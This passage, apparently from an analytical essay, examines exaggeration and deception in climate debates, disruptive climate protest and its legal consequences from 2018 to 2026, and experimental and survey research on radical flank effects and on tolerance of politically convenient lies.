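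The samples were small. The second experiment had about 22 people in each group, so it was likely to detect an effect only if it was very large, more than 0.8 standard deviations. It also relied on priming, a technique whose results other psychologists have often failed to reproduce. It did not include a hopeful video, so only the first experiment compared frightening messages with encouraging ones.

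Later findings were more mixed. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers on frightening messages, mostly about health. The studies had more than 27,000 participants in total. The messages had a moderate effect in the intended direction and worked better when they told people what to do. In 2016 Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding found that optimistic news about carbon emissions can reduce people's motivation by making the danger seem smaller.

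Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test on climate, trying 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A gloomy message increased willingness to share climate information on social media by 12 percentage points, more than any other intervention. But it reduced people's effort on a dull task that paid for planting real trees. The intervention that most strengthened belief in climate change raised it by only about two points.

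Fear therefore seems to attract attention but do little to make people act. A campaign that exaggerates to win headlines may succeed, but one meant to change how people vote or travel is unlikely to gain much from a more frightening forecast. In the break-even calculation, b is probably small for most climate exaggerations, even if nobody exposes them.

### What the oil companies knew

The best-documented deception in this dispute came from the campaigners' opponents. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes reported in *Science* in 2023 that Exxon's scientists had predicted global warming accurately from the late 1970s onwards, at an average of about 0.2°C per decade. Yet in 1997 the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an audience in Beijing that the Earth was cooler than it had been 20 years earlier.

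In an earlier study, published in 2017, Supran and Oreskes compared what Exxon and Mobil, which merged in 1999, said to different audiences. About 80% of the internal documents that took a position accepted that people were warming the planet. Only 12% of the companies' newspaper advertisements did so, while 81% expressed doubt.

Trade groups behaved similarly. In 1995 scientists advising the Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobby, drafted a paper stating that the basic science of the greenhouse effect "cannot be denied", but the coalition went on questioning it in public. According to a 1998 plan drawn up at the American Petroleum Institute, victory would come when average citizens recognised "uncertainties in climate science". In 2009 a lobbying firm working for the coal industry sent Congress about a dozen forged letters that opposed a climate bill in the names of local charities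 and civil rights groups.

The forged letters were clearly deceptive. Exxon's case is harder to classify, because what its scientists knew does not prove what Raymond believed, and the company says its critics quote documents selectively. In 2019 a New York judge rejected a claim that Exxon had misled investors about the costs of future climate rules, a narrower question than whether it had misled the public about science. But Exxon's managers had received their scientists' forecasts for years, so ignorance does not convincingly explain advertisements that contradicted those forecasts.

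Some people think this record entitles the other side to lie as well. A week after Gleick's confession, the philosopher James Garvey asked in the *Guardian* whether the lie might be justified if it hindered an organisation delaying action on a grave danger. That argument would at most excuse lying to Heartland, not to the public.

There is also the practical objection that an exposed lie does far more damage to climate scientists than to oil companies. The companies did not need anyone to trust them, because they only needed people to feel unsure, and a quarrel in which both sides appear to be lying produces that feeling very well. Climate scientists need trust because they are asking people to believe a specific and unwelcome claim.

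### Exaggeration as a case for deregulation

In December 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, which obliged it to limit emissions from vehicles. Opponents of regulation first used the scandals of 2009 against this finding. Several states and industry groups asked the agency to reconsider it, citing the stolen emails and the glacier error. The EPA refused in 2010, and a federal appeals court upheld the finding in 2012.

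The same charge had more success once the government made it. In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order on "gold standard science", which cited federal agencies' use of RCP8.5 as an example of misleading the public. In July the Department of Energy published a report by five researchers known for doubting mainstream climate projections. They argued that many models and scenarios projected too much warming, and that warming would probably do less economic harm than commonly believed. The same day, the EPA relied on the report in proposing to repeal the 2009 finding.

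More than 85 scientists wrote a rebuttal of over 400 pages, accusing the report's five authors of selecting evidence. The National Academies concluded in September that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had since become stronger. The American Geophysical Union's *Endangerment Letter Signees* (2025) lists past and present leaders of the union among the first to sign a protest letter. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the way the Department of Energy set up the group broke the law on advisory committees.

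The EPA repealed the finding anyway in February 2026. It justified the final rule mainly on legal grounds, arguing that Congress had never given it power to regulate vehicles because of global climate change, and it did not depend on the five researchers' science. The administration had announced in January that the United States would leave the IPCC.

The complaint about RCP8.5 was partly fair, and climate scientists had made it five years earlier. But it had little bearing on the finding, which the EPA issued two years before the scenario was published. If scientists had been more careful, the administration would have lost a good example, but the finding would probably not have survived. The EPA had rejected the same kind of complaint in 2010, and by 2026 the evidence for the finding was stronger, but the agency's leadership had changed.

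## Disruptive climate protest and the reaction to it, 2018 to 2026

By 2018 some climate campaigners had decided that good evidence was not enough. Global emissions had risen by about 60% since 1990 despite decades of reports, treaties and lobbying. Extinction Rebellion (XR) began in Britain that year, planning to fill the streets with protesters and have enough of them arrested to fill the police cells. Some of its members later started two smaller groups. Insulate Britain blocked motorways in the autumn of 2021 to demand better-insulated homes, and from February 2022 Just Stop Oil demanded an end to new oil and gas projects. In Germany, members of Last Generation began gluing themselves to roads in early 2022.

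### How disruption was meant to work

XR's main strategist was Roger Hallam, a former organic farmer who had studied protest at King's College London. In *Common Sense for the 21st Century* (Hallam, 2019) he proposed that 5,000 to 10,000 people occupy the centre of a capital city, break the law openly and stay strictly nonviolent. He expected others to join if the government left them alone, and still more to join if it arrested them, because the public would see pensioners and students going to jail for their beliefs. He thought a regime that faced this for a week or two would very probably collapse or give way.

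Hallam relied on research by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who had found that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones. In New Left Review, Zion Lights, an XR spokesperson, put the tipping point at 3.5% of the population, or about two million people in Britain. But most of the campaigns in that research aimed to remove a dictator or an occupying army. There is little sign that the British public wanted a revolution, and Hallam won 924 votes when he stood for the European Parliament in London in May 2019.

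Extinction Rebellion (XR) occupied several sites in London for 11 days in April 2019, and police made more than 1,100 arrests. On 1 May the House of Commons declared a climate emergency, and in June Britain adopted a legal target of net zero emissions by 2050, 25 years later than XR had demanded. Ministers had asked their official advisers about a tougher target in October 2018, about two weeks before XR's public launch, so the protests did not start the process that led to the law, though they may have made it easier to pass.

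Hallam insisted on honesty towards the police. Before XR blocked five London bridges in November 2018, he and others told officers what they planned and agreed to move for ambulances. He said the arrests that followed were calm because this had built trust. The organisers at Seabrook had also shared their plans in advance.

### The forecast of six billion deaths

XR's first demand was that the government "tell the truth" about the climate. Hallam accused established environmental groups of telling the public only what they thought it could cope with. Stephen Schneider had worried about something similar in 1989.

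In August 2019 Hallam appeared on the interview programme HARDtalk. According to the transcript from BBC World News (2019), he first said that there "could be" only a billion people left within a teenager's lifetime. About a minute later he forecast "the slaughter, death and starvation of six billion people this century" and added, "That's what the science predicts".

In *Statement on Zion Lights, Michael Shellenberger and the Breakthrough Institute* (Extinction Rebellion, 2020), XR later traced the number to a misprint in a May 2019 *Guardian* article that quoted the climate scientist Johan Rockström. He had said it was hard to see how a world 4°C warmer could accommodate "eight billion people or maybe even half of that". The journalist misheard "eight billion" as "a billion", and the newspaper corrected the quotation only after Hallam's interview.

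Hallam's forecast predates the misprint. His booklet, dated a month before the article, already predicts six to seven billion deaths "within the next generation or two". He reasoned that a world 5°C warmer could support only one billion people, so the rest would die. His footnote cites a 2017 paper by Yangyang Xu and Veerabhadran Ramanathan. According to a summary by the IGSD (2017), an environmental policy institute, they estimated that catastrophic warming would expose about 5.5 billion people to deadly heat, a figure that does not count deaths. They labelled the risk from warming above 5°C "unknown??", using the question marks to show that this was a subjective judgement. Hallam also assumed that the world would warm by 5°C within a generation or two, far faster than mainstream projections.

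Four scientists assessed Roger Hallam's claim of six billion deaths for Science Feedback's *Prediction by Extinction Rebellion's Roger Hallam*. Three rejected it, including Amber Kerr, who studies farming and found it hard to see how even the worst scenarios for food could kill more than the low hundreds of millions. The fourth, Peter Kalmus, agreed that science does not predict six billion deaths but thought nobody could rule them out, particularly if climate change led to nuclear war. That possibility is a reason to study extreme outcomes, as Luke Kemp and colleagues urged in *Climate Endgame* (2022), but it does not justify predicting them. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie replied in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (2022) that scientists and the public already gave such scenarios too much attention.

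XR's spokespeople had to defend Hallam's figure. On 9 October 2019 the BBC's Andrew Neil asked Lights for the evidence that billions would die. She conceded that scientists disputed the claims but said that the deaths were going to happen. She later told HumanProgress that she had refused to defend the figure and that XR's media trainers had told her off, saying they had scientists who would back it. Her refusal on air was less complete than she recalled, but her objection was sound because a campaign should not choose a figure first and then look for scientists to support it.

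By 2020 Lights had left XR and was working for a pro-nuclear campaign group. XR accused her of a deliberate publicity campaign to discredit the movement. It also responded to the forecast, writing that the prospect was horrifying whether one billion or six billion people died. Because XR's first demand was for truth, it should have cared about a difference of five billion deaths. XR's German branch disowned Hallam in November 2019, but for belittling the Holocaust rather than for the forecast.

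Hallam has since done much the same with another source. He co-founded a campaign called "4 Billion Dead", named after a figure in a 2025 report by British actuaries and the University of Exeter. According to climatetippingpoints.info's *Fact-Check* (2026), the report's table gives four billion deaths at 3°C to illustrate how a risk dashboard might work, and labels the figure "not a prediction or central scenario". One of the report's authors confirmed that the number was not based on any analysis. Newspapers had also missed the label, so the initial mistake was easy to make.

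Nothing suggests that Hallam disbelieves his forecasts, so they are exaggerations rather than lies. But he presented his own inference as a scientific finding, and he kept making such claims for years after scientists corrected him.

### Who could stop an unpopular action?

XR let anyone who followed its ten principles, including nonviolence, act in its name. In September 2019 Hallam and others tested this policy with a plan to close Heathrow airport by flying small drones nearby. XR did not adopt the plan, and at least one member, a Cambridge lecturer, left over it.

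The next dispute, over a protest on commuter trains in east London on 17 October 2019, did more damage. A few activists climbed onto the trains, and at Canning Town passengers dragged two men off a roof and some of the crowd kicked them. The target was hard to explain, because electric trains pollute far less than cars and most of the passengers were on their way to work.

Many XR members opposed the Tube action before it took place. Left Foot Forward reported that 73% of 3,754 activists who voted in an online poll opposed it in all circumstances, and that an assembly of about 1,500 had voted against it the day before. In *Today's tube action* (Extinction Rebellion, 2019), the group admitted that "very few people in XR wanted this to happen" and apologised to those affected. Some of the planners withdrew after hearing the objections. The rest went ahead, and nobody had the authority to stop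 them. The reaction led other activists to cancel a planned shutdown of Gatwick airport.

On New Year's Eve 2022, XR's British organisation announced under the headline "We quit" that it would temporarily stop using public disruption as its main tactic. It promised to put "relationships over roadblocks" and invited 100,000 people to a lawful gathering at Parliament in April. But XR NYC kept disruption among its own tactics, as it explained in *Response to XR UK's 'We Quit' Announcement*, and many of the British activists who wanted more disruption had already joined Just Stop Oil.

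Those newer groups were much smaller than XR and departed from Hallam's own theory. He had written that change depended mainly on how many people took part, that small, high-risk stunts achieved little, and that economic disruption could turn onlookers against a movement that did not yet have wide support. In November 2022, 45 Just Stop Oil activists climbed gantries over the M25, London's orbital motorway, and stopped traffic on four days.

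### Malm's case for sabotage

Andreas Malm, a human ecologist at Lund University in Sweden, thought the movement was too gentle. In *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021), which contains no instructions despite its title, he argued that XR had misread history in claiming that only nonviolence works. He noted that the suffragettes burned empty buildings and the African National Congress sabotaged power stations, and argued that such radicals made moderates look reasonable. He wanted activists to damage machines that burn fossil fuels, beginning with luxuries such as large cars, but never to injure people. In 2007 he had helped to let down the tyres of such cars in Stockholm.

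James Wilt, a Canadian writer who shares much of Malm's politics, replied that Malm had hardly considered what the state would do to the saboteurs and everyone around them. Malm's account of history is also open to question. The suffragettes suspended their campaign in 1914, four years before Parliament gave some women the vote, and historians still disagree about whether their arson helped.

One of Malm's own examples supports Wilt. In 2016 and 2017 Jessica Reznicek and Ruby Montoya burned construction machinery and pierced valves on the Dakota Access pipeline, which carries oil from North Dakota to Illinois. They injured nobody and later confessed in public. Oil began to flow in June 2017, after a delay of weeks or months at most. Reznicek received eight years in prison, under a sentencing rule for terrorism, and Montoya six. Malm could answer that two people are not a movement and that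 many such attacks might frighten investors. But to test this, a movement would have to find hundreds of people willing to go to prison for years.

### New laws and longer sentences

The British government openly tightened protest law in response to climate blockades. XR's blockades of 2019 prompted the protest clauses in the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022, which replaced the common-law offence of public nuisance with a statutory one that carries up to ten years in prison. After Insulate Britain blockaded motorways, ministers tried to add further offences to the same bill, but the House of Lords rejected them. They became law in the Public Order Act 2023, which made it a crime for protesters to lock themselves to people or objects, dig tunnels, or interfere with key national infrastructure such as roads and oil terminals.

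Judges also gave harsher sentences. Hallam and four others had used a Zoom call to recruit people for the M25 protest. In July 2024 a judge sentenced Hallam to five years in prison and the others to four years each, according to the Court of Appeal's *R v Hallam and Others Press Summary* (2025). These were the longest sentences yet given in Britain for a nonviolent protest (AEJ UK's *Just Stop Oil stops?*). The prosecution presented evidence that the protest had delayed more than 700,000 vehicles by over 50,000 hours in total. The average delay was about four minutes per vehicle, but some people missed flights, funerals and medical appointments.

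Sixteen Just Stop Oil activists appealed their sentences, and on 7 March 2025 the Court of Appeal cut six and upheld ten, including those of two women who had thrown soup at the glass over Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*. Byline Times (2025) reported that the five Zoom planners' combined sentences fell from 21 years to 15. Hallam's sentence fell to four years. The appeal judges found that the trial judge had wrongly ignored the planners' conscientious motives, according to the BBC's *JSO co-founder's sentence reduced by appeal court*.

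English courts had traditionally been lenient towards such defendants. The barrister Ni Chearnaigh (2026) traces this principle to a 2006 judgment by Lord Hoffmann, who described an understanding that protesters would show restraint and accept their punishment, and the courts would take their motives into account. The appeal preserved part of that understanding, but people who planned a peaceful blockade still went to prison for years.

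German prosecutors used a law written for organised crime against Last Generation. In May 2023 police searched 15 properties on suspicion that the group's members had formed or supported a criminal organisation. The authorities also took over the group's website and posted a notice that Last Generation was a criminal organisation. No court had ruled that it was, and the authorities then withdrew the wording. In May 2024 prosecutors in Neuruppin, near Berlin, charged five members with forming a criminal organisation, citing attacks on oil pipelines and an airport as well as blockades. By then the group had announced that its members would stop gluing themselves to roads.

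In October 2022 a lorry ran over a cyclist in Berlin, and a special rescue vehicle got stuck in traffic behind a Last Generation protest. The emergency doctor at the scene noted that the delay made no difference to her treatment, but politicians and newspapers blamed the activists for her death. The doctor's note could not easily help the activists, since the next blockade might well delay an ambulance when the delay did matter.

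Activists received these British and German penalties for actions such as climbing a gantry, regardless of whether they had told the truth about the climate.

### The pipeline verdict against Greenpeace

Truthfulness did matter in the American case against Greenpeace. In 2016 and 2017 thousands of people camped near the Standing Rock Sioux reservation in North Dakota to stop the Dakota Access pipeline. Its developer, Energy Transfer, sued Greenpeace, and on 19 March 2025 a jury awarded the company about $667 million.

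The jury found Greenpeace's American organisation liable for helping protesters commit trespass and nuisance, and for defamation over what it had told the public and the pipeline's banks. It also found two related Greenpeace bodies liable for defamation. The disputed statements included claims that the company had deliberately desecrated burial grounds and that the pipeline crossed tribal land. Whether the second claim is true depends partly on which boundary one accepts, because the route runs just outside the present reservation, through land that the tribe says an 1851 treaty guaranteed to it. Greenpeace said it had repeated what the tribe and others were already saying.

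A finding of defamation means the jurors considered the statements false and damaging, but it does not prove that Greenpeace's staff knew they were false. It is therefore weaker evidence of lying than the size of the award suggests. The jurors also came from the county where the protests took place. A committee that observed the trial called it fundamentally unfair, citing a biased judge and jury, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *SLAPP lawsuit violated Greenpeace's rights to a fair trial, lawyers say* (2026). The committee was not neutral either. One member, Steven Donziger, is known for winning a large judgment against the oil company Chevron in Ecuador, which an American court later found he had obtained by fraud.

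Judge James Gion reduced the award to $345 million, still several times the annual budget of Greenpeace's American organisation. On 2 November 2026 he refused a new trial, rejecting Greenpeace's arguments about biased jurors (Bismarck Source's *Judge Refuses Second Trial in $345 Million Dakota Access Pipeline Lawsuit* (2026)). Greenpeace (2026) said it would appeal, and the case now goes to the North Dakota Supreme Court. Greenpeace International has also sued Energy Transfer in the Netherlands under rules against lawsuits meant to silence critics. That case was moving forward in June (Drugmand's *Greenpeace's Dutch Anti-SLAPP Case Against Oil Pipeline Giant Advances* (2026)).

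### Insulation and oil licences

Insulate Britain demanded that the government insulate all social housing by 2025 and every home by 2030. Judges jailed nine of its members in November 2021 for defying a court order to stay off the motorways, and early the next year the group said it had failed. But researchers at Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, credit the unpopular blockades with greatly raising the profile of home insulation, which helped more moderate groups win policy changes, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*.

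The protests plausibly drew attention to insulation, because the group had put its demand in its name, but their effect on policy is much less certain. In November 2022 the government promised £6 billion for energy efficiency from 2025. By then, gas prices had soared since the blockades. The regulator's cap on a typical household's yearly energy bill rose from £1,277 in October 2021 to £3,549 a year later, before subsidies. The protests may have put insulation on ministers' list of options, but the bills explain the spending, because any government paying part of them had a strong reason to want homes that needed less heating.

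Just Stop Oil claimed a clearer victory when it announced on 27 March 2025 that it would end its protests the next month. It said it was stopping because its first demand, no new oil and gas licences, was "now government policy" (The Canary's *Just Stop Oil* (2025)). It also said that it had kept 4.4 billion barrels of oil in the ground and that courts had ruled new licences unlawful.

The main claim about policy was largely true. Labour had promised in 2023 to issue no licences for new fields and kept that policy after winning the 2024 election. The other claims were exaggerated. Nobody can know whether companies would have extracted all 4.4 billion barrels. The January 2025 court ruling concerned permission to develop two already licensed fields, and Greenpeace and another campaign group, Uplift, had brought the case. In November 2025 the government confirmed that it would license no new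 fields but decided to allow some new drilling connected to existing ones.

The protests probably did not cause Labour's policy. While Just Stop Oil was most active, the Conservative government announced at least 100 new oil and gas licences, the opposite of what the group demanded. Labour's leader, Keir Starmer, condemned the group and wanted tougher sentences for people who blocked roads. The International Energy Agency had found in 2021 that a world on course for net zero needed no new oil and gas fields, which gave any party with a net zero target a reason to stop licensing them. Denmark, then the European Union's largest oil producer, had ended its licensing rounds in December 2020, more than a year before Just Stop Oil existed.

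James Skeet, one of the group's spokespeople, said its idea was "to aim for a winnable demand" and so prove that the tactics worked, according to Smithsonian Magazine. But a demand that the likely next government already finds attractive is a poor test of a tactic, because the government may well meet it without any protest. The protests could still have made the issue more prominent and the moderates' version of the demand look reasonable. Researchers tested this possibility by surveying the public around the time of the M25 protest.

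Oscar Berglund, who studies public policy, doubted that Just Stop Oil stopped because it had succeeded. He pointed to tougher policing and the group's unpopularity, as only about 17% of the British public broadly supported what it did (Gold Radio's *Direct action group Just Stop Oil holds final protest*). The timing fits his explanation better. Labour won the election in July 2024, but the group continued for another nine months, and it announced its end less than three weeks after the Court of Appeal confirmed that its members could expect years in prison.

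## What experiments and protest statistics show, 1984 to 2026

Researchers cannot directly test whether Labour would still have opposed new oil and gas licences without Just Stop Oil's blockades in the early 2020s. They have instead studied donations, election results and opinion polls, and have run experiments in which people read about invented protests. They have learned a good deal about disruption and violence, but much less about lying.

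### Contrast and association

The sociologist Herbert Haines named the radical flank effect in a 1984 study of civil rights funding. According to Waging Nonviolence (2022), he examined donations to seven major American civil rights organisations up to 1970. Haines found that white groups gave more to moderate organisations, such as the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), as other civil rights groups became more militant. Many people had expected a "white backlash", in which militant protest would cost the whole movement its white supporters.

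Haines's figures cannot show that the militants caused the increase in donations. In the same years, Americans watched police attack peaceful marchers on television, Congress passed new civil rights laws and the economy grew, all of which could have encouraged giving. The study is also not evidence about violence alone, because the groups it treats as radical include Martin Luther King's organisation, according to Social Change Lab's summary.

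A radical flank could help or hurt a movement's moderates. It could help through contrast, by making their marches and petitions look reasonable beside burning cars, or hurt through association, if people assume everyone in the movement is alike and blame the moderates for the burning cars too. Andreas Malm was counting on contrast when he called for sabotage, while the leaders of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament feared association when Bertrand Russell began organising sit-downs.

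Both can happen at once. Moderates can try to influence the result by denouncing the radicals to stress how the two groups differ, while their opponents can insist that the groups are the same.

### Experiments with invented groups

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 Americans that tested which effect is stronger. In the first, 1,116 people read about two invented animal rights groups. The researchers varied the first group's demands and tactics separately. It wanted either better conditions on farms or a complete end to eating animals. Its members either marched peacefully or blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat lorries and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same description of a second group, which held demonstrations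 with singing and speeches.

On a seven-point scale, support for the second group averaged 5.25 among people who had just read about radical tactics and 5.01 among the rest. In the second experiment, with 1,656 people and two invented climate groups, the averages were 73.2 and 69.3 out of 100. Each difference is about 0.14 standard deviations. In either experiment, a randomly chosen person who had read about radical tactics would be more supportive than a randomly chosen person who had not about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the tactics made no difference.

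Radical demands had no clear effect on support for the moderate group. Radical tactics made people rate the moderate group's methods as less radical, although its description had not changed, as contrast predicts. But the group that used the radical tactics lost support. In the animal rights experiment, its support fell from 3.94 to 2.99, about four times as much as the moderate group gained.

The experiment is also some evidence against the claim that the harassment of Huntingdon Life Sciences turned the public against animal rights. The radical tactics did not change participants' answers to broader questions, such as whether they planned to eat less meat, which suggests that harassment would have damaged the harassers' reputation more than their cause.

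However, participants read the two descriptions within minutes of each other, which Simpson and colleagues acknowledge made them more likely to contrast the groups than to associate them. Also, no politician or newspaper told participants that the peaceful group was a front for the violent one.

*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) reports different results in two countries. In the British study, 485 participants read a news story about two student groups protesting against a university's cut in environmentally friendly food. In one version, both groups were peaceful. In another, the smaller group harassed people who ignored its petition, and its demonstration injured a security guard. Support for the larger group, which was peaceful in both versions, was 3.36 out of 7 in the first and 4.12 in the second, a difference of 0.50 standard deviations.

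The American study used a story about an anti-fracking campaign and had 455 participants. This time, support for the peaceful group was only 0.16 standard deviations higher when the other group was violent, too little to rule out chance. Support for the violent group averaged 2.70 when the other group was also violent but 1.91 when the other group was peaceful, a difference of 0.54 standard deviations. A possible reason, Dasch and colleagues suggest, is that the American story described the two groups as former allies who had split over tactics. Participants who already sympathised with environmentalism did support the peaceful group more when the other group was violent.

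The large British effect may also be partly luck. The comparison involved 319 people, so a difference had to reach about 0.22 standard deviations to count as statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.14, any significant benefit found in a study of that size would be an overestimate.

Kane (2025) gave the British story to 127 Americans in a student replication, *Replication of The Radical Flank*, and found a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. That result is hard to reconcile with an effect of 0.50, but it is little evidence against an effect of 0.14, because a study this small would have had only about a 12% chance of detecting one.

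*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a much larger French experiment that provides stronger evidence against the idea. A representative sample of 8,001 people read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The extreme actions did not increase support for a more moderate climate group. They also made people less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of policies such as a carbon tax, and these effects were larger for more extreme actions.

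### The surveys around the M25 protest

Researchers rarely know about a real protest early enough to survey people beforehand. Social Change Lab learned in advance that Just Stop Oil planned to block the M25 motorway from 7 to 11 November 2022. It surveyed 1,741 people through the polling company YouGov on 4 November and reached 1,415 of them again between 14 and 21 November. It asked about Just Stop Oil, climate policies and Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental group that served as the moderate faction.

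*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, *Nature Sustainability*, 2024) reports that support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The rise was largest among people who had also become more aware of Just Stop Oil.

The United Nations climate conference in Egypt began on 6 November, so people would have heard more about climate change even without the motorway protests. The researchers reply that if general climate news had caused the result, people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil should also have become more supportive of climate policies, and they did not. That is a reasonable answer, but people who followed the news closely that fortnight might still have learned more about both groups.

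Even if the link is entirely causal, it explains only part of the increase. Each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, because 87% of people said they had already heard of Just Stop Oil before the blockade. The expected gain is therefore

0.21 × 0.09 ≈ 0.02 points,

while average support actually rose by 0.06 points. About two-thirds of the rise must have come from something else.

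Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with slightly less support for climate policies, although the link was weak enough to be due to chance. The blockade may have won Friends of the Earth some goodwill without increasing support for the policies it wants governments to adopt.

| Study | People compared | Change in support for the moderate group |
|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 1,116 | +0.14 standard deviations |
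| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 1,656 | +0.14 |
| Dasch and colleagues, UK | 319 | +0.50 |
| Dasch and colleagues, US | 305 | +0.16, could be chance |
| Kane, US | 127 | +0.03, could be chance |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, France | 8,001 | No increase found |
| Ostarek and colleagues, UK surveys | 1,415 | Small rise, partly linked to awareness of the radicals |

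Contrast with radicals seems to help moderate organisations in some settings, but only slightly. They probably need not panic when radicals block a road, but they have little reason to want such protests.

### The trade-off between attention and support

In 2020, Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff described an "activist's dilemma" in which blocking a highway or damaging property gets a movement noticed but makes people like it less. In all six of their experiments, extreme tactics reduced participants' support for the movement, and in five they also reduced support for the cause itself. This seems to happen because people find it hard to identify with someone who smashes windows.

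An earlier version of their paper, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, also included a survey of political activists. Many were willing to use extreme tactics because they thought these would win over the public. If that is typical, some campaigners use disruption because they misjudge its effects, not because they accept losing public support in exchange for attention.

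Other researchers have also found that disruptive activists become unpopular, but not that their cause does. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two studies by Nylund and colleagues, one of 178 Australian psychology students and one of 511 British adults. Participants thought less of activists who blockaded property and sprayed it with paint but showed no sign of turning against climate action. Philippe Joly and colleagues likewise found in a 2025 survey experiment that people disliked mass obstruction without significantly changing their views on the activists' goals. It made no difference whether the story included vigilantes attacking the protesters.

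The French experiment did find damage to the cause, and its larger sample may explain why the results disagree. A sample of 511 people can easily miss a small drop in support for a carbon tax that a sample of 8,001 would detect. Disruption most likely does slight harm to the cause and much more to the activists themselves.

All these experiments measure the drawbacks of disruption better than its benefits. The researchers pay every participant to read about the protest, so a peaceful march gets as much attention as a blockade. Outside the experiment, most people never hear about the march. Such an experiment would not have measured the publicity that Insulate Britain brought to home insulation.

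### Nonviolence and the fall of governments

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, whose work inspired Roger Hallam, compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006. About 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns and 26% of the violent ones reached their goals. Chenoweth and Stephan think the main reason is participation. Far more people will join a march or a strike than a guerrilla army, and a large, varied crowd is more likely to include relatives and friends of the soldiers the government sends against it.

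Most of these campaigns aimed to remove a dictator or an occupying army, so the figures are very weak evidence about a campaign for home insulation. A dictator can fall when the police refuse orders, but no single event like that decides whether people eat meat or build reactors. Democratic governments can also wait for an election instead of conceding.

There are other reasons for caution. Activists may take up arms because a regime is too brutal for anything else to work, in which case the brutality explains both the violence and the failure. Campaigns classed as nonviolent also often included some rioting. In 2018 Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found that riots and other unarmed violence had accompanied many successful movements for democracy. Both methods have also become less successful. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 had succeeded,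 compared with 8% of violent ones.

The tipping point that Extinction Rebellion cited, 3.5% of the population, describes past campaigns and does not guarantee that future ones will succeed. Chenoweth has since pointed to campaigns that failed despite exceeding that level, including the uprising in Bahrain that began in 2011.

### Riots and votes

Omar Wasow's 2020 study of Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 is more relevant to campaigners in a democracy. He found that nonviolent protests, particularly when police or mobs attacked the protesters, led newspapers and politicians to talk about civil rights. The Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5% in nearby counties. When protesters started the violence, newspapers and politicians talked about crime and order instead.

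Wasow used rainfall to separate the effect of riots from other differences between places. Riots broke out in more than 100 cities after the assassination of Martin Luther King in April 1968, but fewer people riot in the rain. If rain that April affected the November election only by preventing riots, comparing wet and dry places shows the riots' effect on the vote. Wasow estimated that they moved white voters towards the Republicans by between 1.5% and 7.9%. Richard Nixon, the Republican candidate, won the popular vote by less than one percentage point, so even a 1.5% shift could have affected the result.

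The method depends on rain having no other connection with the vote. Storms cover whole regions, and the wet regions may have differed politically from the dry ones in ways he did not fully account for. His estimate also has a wide range. But he had direct evidence from newspapers and congressional speeches of how the change might have happened, which makes the result more believable than the election figures alone.

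Some violence has had the opposite effect. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found in 2019 that Los Angeles voters voted more liberally on local ballot measures after the 1992 riot. In Barcelona in 2016, by contrast, a riot began during a survey. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza compared people interviewed before and after it and found that support for the anti-austerity movement had dropped by about 12 percentage points, with the smallest change among strong supporters. Dasch and colleagues cite a study in which Green parties won fewer votes near sites of sabotage by environmental campaigners.

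In 2021, Seyed Nima Orazani and colleagues combined the results of many experiments on violent and nonviolent movements. Nonviolent protest increased support by 0.25 standard deviations. Violent protest changed it by −0.04, with a margin of error from −0.19 to 0.12, so it had no clear effect on average. On these figures, a movement that turns violent mainly misses out on the support it could have won peacefully.

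But participants in these experiments had nothing to fear from the people they read about. Violence often works by frightening its target, whatever the public thinks. An opinion survey would not have shown why the Hall family closed their guinea pig farm.

### Do people excuse lies told for their own side?

In 2012, on the American radio programme *This American Life*, the performer Mike Daisey described armed guards, 12-year-old workers and people with mangled limbs at a Chinese factory that made Apple products. The producers then discovered that he had invented some of it. Daisey defended himself by saying that he had made people care about the workers.

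His case inspired the experiment in Mueller and Skitka's *Liars, Damned Liars, and Zealots* (2017). Participants gave their views on federal funding for Planned Parenthood, an American organisation that provides contraception and abortions, and said how far they saw it as a moral issue. They then read a monologue supporting the funding, which they believed had been on public radio. The researchers told a random half that fact-checkers had found it true, and the other half that fact-checkers had found it false. Everyone then judged whether the speaker had been justified.

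According to *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction*, people with a moral conviction see their position as a fact about the world, as obvious as two plus two equalling four. They are therefore likely to think an opponent is wrong in the same way as someone who gets that sum wrong.

Supporters of the funding were more accepting of the lie if they saw the issue in moral terms. According to UIC Today's *Study examines tolerance of political lies for shared views*, opponents condemned the speaker whether the monologue was true or false. All groups still valued honesty, so the supporters thought the lie did some harm but that the cause made up for it.

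If campaigners' audiences behave in the same way, campaigners would lose little support from committed supporters by lying and gain little from committed opponents by telling the truth. Honesty would matter mainly to everyone else, who usually decide elections and whom a campaign most needs to persuade. The finding may also explain why supporters often fail to enforce honesty norms. They hear most of a movement's claims, but they are also the most inclined to forgive a false one, and outsiders who complain sound to them like opponents.

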